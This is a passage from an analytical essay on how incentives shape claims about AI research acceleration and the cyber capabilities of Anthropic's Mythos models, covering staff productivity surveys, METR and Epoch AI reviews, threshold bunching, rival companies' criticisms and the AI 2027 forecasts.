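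The public version also contained unflattering material. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and applied the higher rating retroactively to February. It disclosed an internal-only model that could diagnose 62.8% of a set of difficult problems its staff had solved, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical about AI risk, thought the company had revealed a lot that it did not have to.

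Someone could show that a motive produced the words "not yet" only with evidence of how the sentence was written, such as a draft in which "about 2" was changed to "not yet 2" and a message explaining the change.

### The February report and its survey

Anthropic had reached a reassuring conclusion about automated research once before. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

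METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked an intermediate case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but can't yet replace the researchers. That speedup can be dangerous in itself, so arguing that the model couldn't yet replace researchers did not settle the question.

A lot depended on the staff survey that METR had faulted for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace one of their colleagues, and all 20 say no. The true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one of the 20 had said yes, the upper limit would rise to about 22%. So it matters that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no, even though it was only one answer. A single yes may also come from the person who has learned to use the model best.

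Coarse answer options can hide large differences. A "no" to a question about replacing researchers can mean that the model is nearly useless or that it does everything except choose the next project. A company could therefore get the same survey result with an acceleration factor of 1.1 as with one of 1.9. Answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Someone who hears "replace a colleague" may think of everything that colleague does in a year, while someone who hears "save you time" may think of yesterday's coding. METR recommended that Anthropic improve its survey and also report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

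### What a fourfold gain in productivity would mean

Anthropic first published its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain in the system card for Mythos Preview, a technical report released with the model. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, complained that nobody outside the company could tell what the estimate meant or how firmly Anthropic believed it. Anthropic had written that it took the figure seriously, but had published almost nothing about the survey. In June it provided some of the missing details, describing the question and giving the number of respondents.

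"Four times as productive" could mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. It could mean that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff, which is a much weaker claim because large teams get in each other's way. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is weaker still because people with AI take on minor tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt thought the first meaning was the most useful and guessed that the true multiplier in that sense was about 1.55.

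To see how labour uplift affects overall progress, Greenblatt assumed that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. AI help speeds up only the algorithms, and the researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. If L is the labour uplift, the acceleration factor is

⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

The exponent 0.55 measures how much research depends on people's work rather than on experiments. Greenblatt was unsure of it and thought 0.3 and 0.7 were also somewhat plausible. The table gives the acceleration factor for all three. The last row uses the average answer from informal October polls of Anthropic staff about the best internal model.

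| Labour uplift | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 (staff survey on Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (staff polls in October) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

A fourfold uplift could thus put Anthropic well below its threshold or just above it. Anthropic estimated that it was well below, because doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about fortyfold. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough, and even with the lowest exponent, about 21-fold would be. Cotra suggested in November that sustaining a doubling might take about a tenfold uplift, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

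Anthropic used the fourfold figure, which sounded like a boast, to argue that the threshold was far away. The argument depended on a conversion between the two that Anthropic did not explain. Incentives could easily influence an undisclosed conversion, since a small change in the exponent can alter the answer a lot and few readers would notice. But honest modellers also disagree about this, as the range from 5 to 40 shows. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic either had its own model or didn't take its survey literally, and asked it to say which.

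Greenblatt's own estimates may have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for October was about 2. But by then Anthropic was using better models than Mythos Preview, so a guess of 1.55 for the labour uplift in spring could still have been right.

### People misjudge their own speed

Staff can be wrong about how much AI helps them even if nobody wants a particular answer. In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

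The trial used tools from early 2025, so its measurement of AI is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains important as evidence of how people judge their own speed. The programmers were paid by the hour and had nothing to sell, yet they felt about 1.25 times as fast as normal while working at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overrated their speed by roughly half. If Anthropic's researchers made the same proportional error, their actual uplift would be about 2.7-fold instead of fourfold. The error need not be the same size at another company with better tools, but it could easily be large.

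METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI now seemed to help. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were presumably the tasks on which it helped most. This kind of trial may get harder to run as AI improves and the results matter more, because it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it.

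This sort of error would tend to make Anthropic's figures too high, while a wish to stay under the threshold would make them too low. The two could partly cancel out, and nobody could tell from the result whether they had. Such evidence can be very loose. METR gave little weight to the October staff polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions on Slack and reported an average twelvefold gain.

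Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to put an upper limit on productivity gains by analysing 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In another note, Thomas Kwa uses Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to argue that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the labour uplift of individual researchers. His calculation avoids relying on people's impressions of their own speed, but it depends on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's count of the code.

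### Bunching

Economists call it bunching when an unusual number of reported values fall just on the favourable side of a threshold. If crossing the threshold has no consequences, about as many values should fall slightly above it as slightly below. If being above it has a downside, some values that belong there are reported below it instead, leaving a gap just above it. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, reported many pollution readings just under the legal limit.

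A single report can't show that estimates bunch just under a threshold, because an honest estimate close to the line will fall below it about half the time. With 40 independent reports between 1.8 and 2.2, we would expect about 20 on each side of 2 if the estimates were honest, and the probability of 30 or more falling below would be about one in 900. Anthropic's case isn't even one proper data point, since METR calculated the 1.97 figure from one indicator and the company publicly said only that the factor was below 2.

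A single developer would take a decade to publish 40 Risk Reports at its fastest permitted pace, and successive reports would not be independent. Other tests are quicker. If Anthropic's acceleration is increasing, its estimates should pass 2 and keep rising. Several reports in a row at about 1.9 would be suspicious if measures with no consequences attached, such as benchmark scores for the same models, kept improving faster. It would also be suspicious if Anthropic found a reason to think its estimate was too high every time the estimate came close to 2, and never found a reason to think it was too low.

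Another way to detect bunching is to compare people who can adjust the figures they report with people who can't. In 2010 the economist Emmanuel Saez showed that American taxpayers' incomes clustered at the level where a tax credit for low earners first reached its maximum. The clustering appeared among self-employed people, who report their own income, but not among employees, whose employers report it for them. Here, one could compare a developer's own estimates with an outside assessor's for the same dates. If the two agreed except near the threshold, the threshold would be the likely cause of the difference.

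The other figures from 2026 are all below 2, but not clustered just under it. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 from METR after it included unreleased models. These estimates come from different data, and the first is only a minimum.

Even a clear cluster of reported values just under a threshold would not prove that anyone had misreported. Marathon times bunch just under four hours because runners close to that time speed up, and their times are real. A developer might likewise slow its research to stay under a threshold, which would be a benefit of having one. A developer can also move the threshold, as Anthropic did in April and July. The policy's changelog records those changes, but a count of reported values would not reveal them.

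## Rivals and critics respond to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, citing its hacking ability. Competitors and opponents of regulation, who had motives of their own, accused the company of using fear to win customers or shape the law. The dispute was about hacking, not research speed, but outsiders could test much of it, so it is possible to judge how reliable the rivals' claims were.

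### From restricted release to general sale

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first members. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the reasoning the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

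On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards against some hacking tasks. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and said the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the order after about three weeks, but Newsday reported that Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved.

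Putting a model on sale in June after treating it as too dangerous to sell in April invites suspicion. Anthropic had said in April that the software industry needed time to prepare. A later release with safeguards was consistent with that reason, but also with a publicity campaign.

Withholding a product normally costs money, which would make Anthropic's warning a statement against its own interest. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. Fable 5 launched only two months after the April announcement, so Amodei was presumably counting time before the announcement. It is hard to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed, because some of the world's largest companies were using the model in the meantime and the restriction made it famous. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue reportedly rose from $47 billion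 in May to $65 billion in August, as Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

### What the rivals and critics said

On a podcast, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, had already made a broader attack in an internal memo five days after the Mythos announcement. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quotes her as writing that Anthropic's story relied on "fear, restriction" and a belief that only a small elite should be in charge of AI. She also called Anthropic's reported revenue inflated. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and competing with Anthropic for business customers, among whom Dresser admitted Anthropic had a large lead, according to Gizmodo.

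OpenAI soon imposed a similar restriction. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its best model with fewer guardrails, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the model was roughly on par with Mythos. In August OpenAI said its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework. OpenAI planned to admit more users than Anthropic, so Altman could consistently think Anthropic had been too restrictive. But dismissing a restriction as marketing is hard to reconcile with adopting one for a similar model.

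Uljan Sharka, the head of the European AI company Domyn, went further in September. "This is a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation," he said in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). He was talking about OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety fears in general, not about Mythos. He said that the technology had plateaued, that the companies had trained their models to behave alarmingly, and that they wanted to support their valuations and gain time to build something that matched the hype. Domyn competes with the American companies by selling AI systems that customers own and control themselves, and the EU had chosen it to build an open-source frontier model.

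The investor David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, made a different complaint in October 2025, six months before Mythos. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that Anthropic wanted rules that big companies could afford and start-ups could not. When Amodei proposed new legislation in November 2026, Sacks said that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but businesses making small custom models could not, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

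Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out, so rules that burden start-ups could hurt people in his line of business. This interest doesn't make him wrong about fixed costs. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic had favoured rules that exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs. Readers can check his claim against the proposals without deciding which man is more sincere.

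Regulatory capture is also a poor reason to doubt Mythos's abilities. A company could use a real danger to obtain rules that favour it, and would probably find this easier than inventing one. Sacks himself said in August that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize", which does not suggest that Anthropic exaggerates the technology's power. In March he had allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than to shut out competitors, according to the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported that Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, also warned that the rules the company wanted could create an oligopoly. His warning is partly against his own interest, because an investor in one of the favoured companies would profit from an oligopoly, but he also co-founded Palantir, another technology company,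 and may have had its interests in mind too.

### Sceptics with less to sell

Some doubters were not Anthropic's competitors. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who said the announcement "smells overhyped". The expert accepted some of the results but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear how much people had helped it find the flaws. These were sensible objections in April. Marcus added that AI could do harm without being generally intelligent. He is known as a critic of AI companies, so agreeing with Anthropic might disappoint some of his readers, but being wrong about a famous model would also be embarrassing.

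People on the alarmed side had reputations at stake as well. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, including on AI safety, had published a video about Mythos within days of the announcement, and critics called it alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, answered that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities. A presenter defending a recent video would normally prefer a firmer answer, so his admission is stronger evidence than another warning would have been.

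The most informative sceptic was the lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, who had used Mythos's results. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and reported four others that were not real. The maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems in a more advanced way than earlier tools. The result also suggests that curl had few flaws left, but the maintainer was reporting a specific test and did not have to guess at Anthropic's intentions.

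### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compiled the public evidence. It separated two abilities that much of the argument had treated as one. An attacker needs to find a vulnerability, which means noticing a weakness in a program, and also to exploit it, which means working out an attack that uses the weakness, for example to run the attacker's own code.

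Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability and plotted the models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but even a three-month lead over the trend would be a real jump for Mythos.

The review also explained why many people had thought the two models were equal. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received. Other tests were too easy to show a difference between the models. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber later scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI had already concluded that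 the best models were close to the maximum score on CyberGym, so the small difference is poor evidence that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic.

Epoch AI had to use some figures from interested parties. Anthropic built one of the four tests that contributed most to Mythos's high score, and many of OpenAI's scores came from OpenAI's own reports. But another of the four tests belonged to the British government, which had no stake in Anthropic's sales. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" and found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI couldn't include this result because the institute had not published an average score, so the index may slightly understate the jump. The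 institute's tests could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn noted, and this matters a great deal in judging how dangerous the model was.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 prominent organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could a larger search. Anthropic had offered Glasswing members up to $100 million of free use, so they were looking much harder than before. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and software and count what it found.

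Epoch AI also cited a claim by the start-up AISLE that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. That supports the sceptics, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Members of Glasswing gave more favourable reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, although Mythos did not find any new classes of flaw. Epoch AI warned that these organisations were not neutral, because they had received the free credits.

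The exploitation result favours Anthropic and is strong evidence against the view that the leap was invented. It also contradicts Sharka's plateau, at least in hacking, since the best models were improving faster than the earlier trend. The result on finding flaws partly favours the sceptics. Epoch AI thought that Mythos was very good at finding them but that earlier models had been too, and that its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both abilities, but the public evidence clearly supported only the leap in exploitation.

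None of this measures the speed of AI research. A model can be seven months ahead in hacking because one training run went well, and progress may then return to its old pace. Anthropic separately claimed that Mythos made its staff four times as productive, but Epoch AI did not test that claim.

### What a rival can gain from praise or scorn

A company will often belittle its competitors, but it can also benefit from making them look strong. Which approach serves it better depends largely on the audience.

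| What the rival says | To whom | What the rival may gain |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor exaggerates | Customers and investors | Sales and a better valuation |
| The competitor is far ahead | The rival's own government | Subsidies, or export controls if the competitor is foreign |
| The competitor's model is dangerous | Regulators | Limits on the competitor |
| Our model is just as powerful | Customers and investors | A share of the competitor's reputation |

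Domyn's position shows how these interests can conflict. Sharka wants European customers to think that the American companies have oversold their products. But one reason for Europe to build its own frontier model is the fear of depending on foreign ones, and that fear is greater if the foreign models are very good. After the American government cut off Fable 5 in June, British officials began studying what losing access to such models would cost the country. Britain had already pointed to a £500 million fund for domestic AI as part of its answer. A company hoping for such funding has a reason to stress the American lead. Sharka's claim of a plateau avoids the conflict fairly well, because a late entrant has a better chance of catching up if the leaders have stopped improving.

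OpenAI could also benefit from the June order, because it released its updated hacking model while Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable. That is poor evidence that OpenAI caused the order. Nothing in the public reporting suggests that OpenAI asked for it, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW.

A firm's business can also shape its leaders' views on who should control AI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) contrasted Amodei, who feared the spread of dangerous abilities, with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI. Nvidia sells chips and is better off selling to many developers than to a few powerful ones, though Huang may sincerely believe his argument. Nvidia was also a member of Project Glasswing, so it had reasons to value Anthropic's model as well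 as to oppose Anthropic's politics.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

The fact that Anthropic profits if people believe Mythos is powerful doesn't imply that Mythos is probably less powerful than Anthropic says, although critics who argue from motive usually draw that conclusion. A rival profits if people believe the opposite, and if profiting from a claim made it false, Mythos would both be and not be a great advance.

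A motive does reduce how much we learn from the fact that someone made a claim. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Mythos is a leap or not. Anthropic would announce a leap with a probability of 0.9 if there were one and 0.6 if there were not. After such an announcement, a rival would belittle it with a probability of 0.6 if the leap were real and 0.8 if it were not. The odds that the leap is real become

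1 × (0.9/0.6) × (0.6/0.8) = 1.125,

or a probability of about 53%. After hearing both companies, the listener knows hardly more than before. Now suppose an independent tester reports a leap, which would happen 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time otherwise. The odds rise to about 10, or 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it was more useful to wait for the tests than to argue about who was more greedy.

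Sacks's charge of fear-mongering is an extreme example of uninformative testimony. He had made it against Anthropic before Mythos was announced, and would probably have repeated it whatever the model could do. Listeners therefore learned little about Mythos from it, just as they learned little from the Air Force's yearly warnings about Soviet superiority. But his argument about the cost of regulation can be judged without trusting him.

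When Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, it was asking the public to trust its judgement, and people were right to consider its motives, including the charge that such warnings help to sell shares. The British institute then ran its own tests, and Anthropic's motives had no bearing on the results. Critics who kept talking about marketing after that were challenging Anthropic's word when the public no longer needed to rely on it.

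### When opposed parties bring out the truth

Courts rely on opposed parties to find evidence against each other, and one might hope that competition between AI companies would have the same effect. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when this happens. The parties in their model can withhold evidence but can't forge it, whereas in cheap talk nobody can check any claims.

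Suppose a new model does well on six tests and badly on four, and the developer publishes only the six good results. A trusting listener will think the model is excellent. A rival that knows about the other four results and wants the model to look weak will publish them, so the listener ends up with all ten. If the rival had published only the four bad results first, the developer would have supplied the six good ones. The listener doesn't need to be clever, because whichever way the listener is wrong, one of the parties has the evidence to correct the error and gains by doing so.

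Milgrom and Roberts also found that a clever listener may not need the rival. Someone who knows there are ten tests but sees only six results can assume the other four were bad. The developer would then publish any result that was better than the listener had assumed. But this requires the listener to know what evidence exists and what the developer wants people to believe.

The Mythos dispute met these conditions in part. Google and Microsoft develop AI themselves and had access to the model from the start, so Anthropic could not be sure that a false claim would go unchallenged. OpenAI was not on Anthropic's list of launch partners. It could publish scores for its own models, but Altman had no results of his own to show that Mythos was weaker than Anthropic said. Much of the useful correction came from people who were not rivals, such as curl's lead maintainer, who could compare what Mythos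 had found in curl with what earlier tools had found.

Competition does much less to correct claims about research speed. If Anthropic says that AI has nearly doubled its rate of progress, the evidence is in its own experiment records and unreleased models. OpenAI can doubt the figure but can't publish the missing results. Outsiders can't assume that those results are unfavorable either, because they don't know which measurements Anthropic has made. Sharka ran into this problem in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI replied that their fears came from private tests and models he had never seen. The reply may well be true, but a company could give it to any critic, whatever its tests had found.

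Rivals also fail to correct each other's claims when they share an interest in those claims being believed. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whose models are better, but both gain if investors think that AI in general is powerful and improving quickly. If the four bad results revealed a weakness that OpenAI's models share, publishing them would embarrass OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so OpenAI might prefer to say that its own model is just as good. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5-Cyber, when the press focused on whether OpenAI had matched Mythos.

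By the autumn the leading companies often took the same position. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both published calls for limits, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep people in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen concluded, "Maybe we should believe them."

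OpenAI's decision to join Anthropic's warnings may be weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is. It would be telling if OpenAI could have profited by exposing the warnings as false, but both companies may benefit from rules that keep smaller competitors out, as Sacks believes, or from investors' belief that their products are extraordinarily powerful. Their agreement is stronger evidence that they are worried than that they have measured the speed of research correctly. The companies are least willing to show those measurements to the people with the strongest reason to find a mistake in them, such as Sharka and other competitors with smaller models.

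## Forecasts by safety advocates compared with forecasts by scored panels

Companies keep most of the evidence on research speed to themselves, so outsiders have to forecast it. Some of the best-known forecasts come from people who campaign for AI safety and want governments to act. Others come from panels whose members earn money or a ranking for being accurate. So far, both groups have guessed too low on several important questions, although their incentives might suggest that the campaigners would guess too high and the panels would be about right.

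### What safety advocates gain and lose

Organisations that warn about AI depend on donations, and an urgent problem tends to attract more money and more journalists than a distant one. Since a new law can take years, someone who wants one also has a reason to say that the danger will arrive soon.

Advocates also influence each other. Cotra thanked Ryan Greenblatt for help with the modelling in the November post on research speed, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments. All three publish their own estimates. When forecasters read each other's drafts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

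There is little public evidence about how safety advocates' forecasts are funded. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion, accepts donations. An online profile, *AI Futures Project*, lists an $80,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 the fund distributed $34.33 million, 86% of it for AI safety. Funding is therefore available to people who worry about AI, but this doesn't show that donors give more for earlier dates. Testing that would require comparing a group's income before and after it changed its forecast, which nobody seems to have done.

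Safety advocates also have reasons to make less alarming forecasts. If a campaigner predicts a crisis for 2027 and nothing happens, they will face criticism in 2028, and officials may ignore their next warning. A moderate estimate can also look more respectable. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and later raised it above 10%. At least one reader has suspected that social pressure kept the first estimate low, but had no evidence beyond the estimate itself.

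Ties to developers are harder to classify. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and safety researchers often need a company's permission to study its models. Such ties might lead people to soften their warnings about danger, but they give no obvious reason to play down the speed of AI progress, since an investor in Anthropic profits if people think its research is accelerating.

Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he believes his warnings, but it doesn't show that his dates are right.

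### The speedups in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario is a useful test because they made numerical predictions for specific dates and have kept reporting how those predictions turned out.

Their main number was a multiplier for software progress. If a company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in five weeks without recent AI, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier leaves out progress from buying more chips, so it is normally higher than the acceleration factor. The table gives the figures from the scenario's website and from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), along with the 1.9 that the scenario depicted for the end of 2026.

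| Date in the scenario | Stage of AI | Multiplier for software progress |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | existing models | 1.05 |
| April 2025 | existing models | 1.13 |
| December 2025 | better coding agents | 1.30 |
| December 2026 | better coding agents | 1.9 |
| March 2027 | as good as the best human coder | 5 |
| August 2027 | as good as the best human researcher | 25 |
| November 2027 | far better than any human researcher | 250 |
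| December 2027 | far better than any human at every mental task | 2,000 |

The estimate of a fivefold research speedup began with a guess that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast. Research would speed up much less, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated how much faster coding would improve other parts of the work. Concentrating chips on the most urgent project might give a factor of 1.5 to 3, running smaller experiments 1.2 to 2, catching bugs before they waste computing power 1.2 to 2, and designing better experiments 1.1 to 1.5. After a small reduction because copies of one model share blind spots, the product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

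When they applied the same method to superhuman researchers, they got 417. They thought this was too high, so they instead used two rough estimates based on surveys, 24 and 26. Someone who wanted the most alarming defensible number could have kept 417, or at least included it in an average.

They made a similar choice about the present. Around the end of 2024 they asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up progress, and the answers centred on a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, but the website gave 1.05 for December 2024. Lifland later explained that the survey had used a slightly earlier baseline, and that researchers tend to forget how much smaller the effect on overall progress is than the effect on their own work. He couldn't recall exactly how the team had arrived at 1.05. Motives could easily influence undocumented adjustments, but this one made the forecast less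 alarming.

### A best guess or a fast case

The presentation of AI 2027 is easier to criticise than its multipliers. Its introduction called the scenario "our best guess" and named predictive accuracy as the goal. But in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander described it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but the team left the story set in 2027.

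*Takeoff Forecast* also had a later median date for superintelligence than the scenario, in which it arrives in December 2027. Even if superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median at April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

In November 2025 the AI 2027 team added a note to its website saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year and median can differ a lot. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, and each later year 5%, the most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until 2030. Calling 2027 a "best guess" was therefore defensible, though many readers must have taken it to mean the middle of the range. For those readers it had much the same effect as a worst-case estimate, even though the team had disclosed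 the difference elsewhere from the start.

### The argument over the model

The most thorough technical criticism came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, whose *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* addressed the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. The forecast extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling every few months. In part of the model, each doubling took about 10% less time than the one before. Another commentator agreed in *The practical value of flawed models* that this "superexponential" curve was the weakest part, and had set its probability to about zero when experimenting with the code.

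The curve is odd because, once a modeller has chosen it and the current doubling time, the abilities of today's AI hardly affect the forecast. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. If AI can now do 15-minute tasks, it needs about 13 doublings to reach tasks that take a working year, which would take 37 months. If it could do only 15-second tasks today, it would need six more doublings, but the total would rise only to 43 months. With ordinary doublings every 5 months, those six would add 30 months.

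Lifland had released a revised model by the time the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland replied, roughly, that every model of this subject is bad, and that publishing the least bad one lets other people see the reasoning and attack it. This is a good reason to publish the model, but it gives only weak support for the dates. In December 2025 the team added a warning to *Takeoff Forecast* that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

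The team also found an error in a graph it had published, which overstated how fast AI's task lengths were growing. By the end of 2025, the measured lengths had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the original. The error had made the forecast look more alarming, but modellers can make such an error without any motive, and titotal found the team open to criticism and helpful in correspondence.

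Some contributors to the forecast were less alarmed than others. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast's timelines section, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected. The website published both sets of estimates, but the story followed the faster one.

### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later twice in 2025, which a team driven by a wish to alarm people should have been reluctant to do. Its *Timelines Forecast* records that Lifland chose later dates in May after feedback. In December, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the change came from lower expectations of how far AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

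Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion some months late, although its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. They also judged the research speedup to be behind schedule, but this judgment was less objective than the others because no outside measurement existed and they were comparing the prediction with their own lowered estimate.

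The team risked little by admitting that its forecast was running late on benchmark scores, since by then anyone could see it. Lowering its estimate of the research speedup comes close to a statement against interest, because no public data forced the change and it made the team's own story look wrong.

The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By July, according to a note Lifland and Kokotajlo added to their grading, the team thought progress had been about 75% as fast as in the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates slightly earlier and introduced a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

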